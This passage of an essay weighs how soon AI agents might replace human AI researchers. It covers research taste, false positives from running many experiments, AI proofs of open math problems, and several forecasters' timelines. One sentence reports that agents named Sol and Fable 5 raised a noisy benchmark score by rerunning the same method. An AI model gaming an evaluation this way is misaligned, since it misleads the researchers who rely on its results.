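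But researchers use taste in many small choices as well as in large bets. For example, they choose which of two settings to try next, and they often see the results within hours. A lab could use records of its past experiments to train a model to predict which of two proposed changes helped. OpenAI says its researchers now run more experiments with agents, which adds to these records. The model might not predict what works at full size, and the records would omit ideas that nobody thought worth trying. Still, it could take over a large share of everyday decisions.

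A lab might also get by with worse taste by running more experiments, but a larger share of its apparent successes would be false. Suppose a researcher with good taste proposes 100 ideas, of which 10 work, while an agent has to propose 1,000 to include 10 that work. If a test detects 80% of the good ideas but also passes 5% of the bad ones by chance, the researcher's ideas produce about 12 apparent successes and the agent's produce about 58, with 8 real ones in each case.

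The lab can then test the apparent successes a second time. Both lists end up with six or seven good ideas, but the agent has used about 1,060 experiments and the researcher about 110. Here, more experiments can replace taste, but it takes more than nine times as many. That is reasonable when each test takes ten minutes on one chip. It isn't feasible for near-full-size tests, because labs already lack the chips to run all the ones they want.

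The argument that AI will take over research taste last is therefore strongest for rare, expensive choices. Senior researchers will probably hand over small, frequent choices first, because those have faster feedback and more examples, and agents can make more mistakes on them without doing much harm.

### Mathematical proofs as a test

In mathematics, where feedback is nearly perfect, agents can find ideas that experts missed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Many mathematicians had worked on these problems for years.

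The agents also did more than search for counterexamples to other people's conjectures. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. One of the AI proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This makes it hard to argue that agents can't invent methods at all.

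The proofs are weaker evidence about research at AI labs because a computer can check a proof with certainty. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October, and OpenAI had the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, the next day. If each attempt at a problem has a one in 1,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten proofs, and the checker will reject the failed attempts.

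Testing 10,000 training methods requires training a model with each one, and if the test wrongly passes even 5% of the useless methods, hundreds will look good by chance. Agents can also raise a noisy score by rerunning the same method, as Sol and Fable 5 did, whereas rechecking a false proof never makes it true. In training, a model can also practise on millions of proofs with reliable marks, but practising on millions of full training experiments would take an enormous number of chips.

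Solving an open problem also starts after someone has chosen the question. The mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. A new definition may be consistent and still lead nowhere, and no proof checker can determine whether later mathematicians will find it useful. So mathematics, too, requires a kind of taste that gets slow feedback, and the 2026 proofs tested that taste much less than the ability to solve a stated problem.

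Some AI research resembles mathematics in that results are easy to measure. For example, making a training script faster without changing its results has a clear score and quick feedback, so agents should make rapid progress there. Deciding how to train a model that behaves well in situations nobody has thought of is much harder to score, and the feedback is slower.

### When researchers might be replaced

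The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts the order in which AI will take over research. The first milestone is an "automated coder", which the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No layoffs are required, so a lab could pass the milestone while still hiring engineers. In the project's model, AI then takes over research taste, and progress may speed up enormously once AI can do the whole job.

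The project's forecast dates have moved a lot. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved the median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published that November, all the authors thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress a lot. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. They now gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

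Their main evidence was a new METR estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, with its models improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra calculated that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson, too, thought an early date for fully automated AI research was much more likely than before, but thought an intelligence explosion afterwards was only moderately more likely. A doubled pace is a good reason to expect replacement sooner, but it doesn't show that agents have begun to acquire the missing skills, because a lab can speed up a great deal while people still choose the direction of its research.

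Patel reached a similar view by looking at mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel based this partly on how quickly AI went from struggling with hard mathematics to solving famous problems. That speed is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do, but AI research can't be checked the way proofs can, so progress there could be much slower.

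Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives an earlier version of the reasoning. It compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. On this view, very capable AI would be one of many things that have to change together.

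That argument is more convincing for the whole economy than for a few labs. A lab doesn't need new laws or cities to hand a research project to an agent, and it already has the chips, the data and staff who know how to use them. But the agent does need several abilities at once, and in Epoch's test the agents fell short on both invention and execution. Erdil has also shortened his forecast, if "full automation" means roughly the same as "AGI" in the title of the 2025 interview.

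In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal.

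OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents that sometimes complete these multi-day tasks would meet the definition even if they often fail at shorter ones. Two months later, OpenAI's agents were completing fewer than half of the two- to four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. A lab would be unlikely to keep a human intern with that record, but agents, unlike human interns, can make ten attempts overnight.

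OpenAI's 2028 target is an automated researcher that can work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet it while people still choose the questions and decide which results to trust. The AI Futures Project is forecasting more capable AI that can replace the best researchers. Epoch plans to repeat and expand its test of invention. If agents can match a good human method they have never seen, within a similar budget and with an honest write-up, that will be better evidence of replacement than a lab's announcement.
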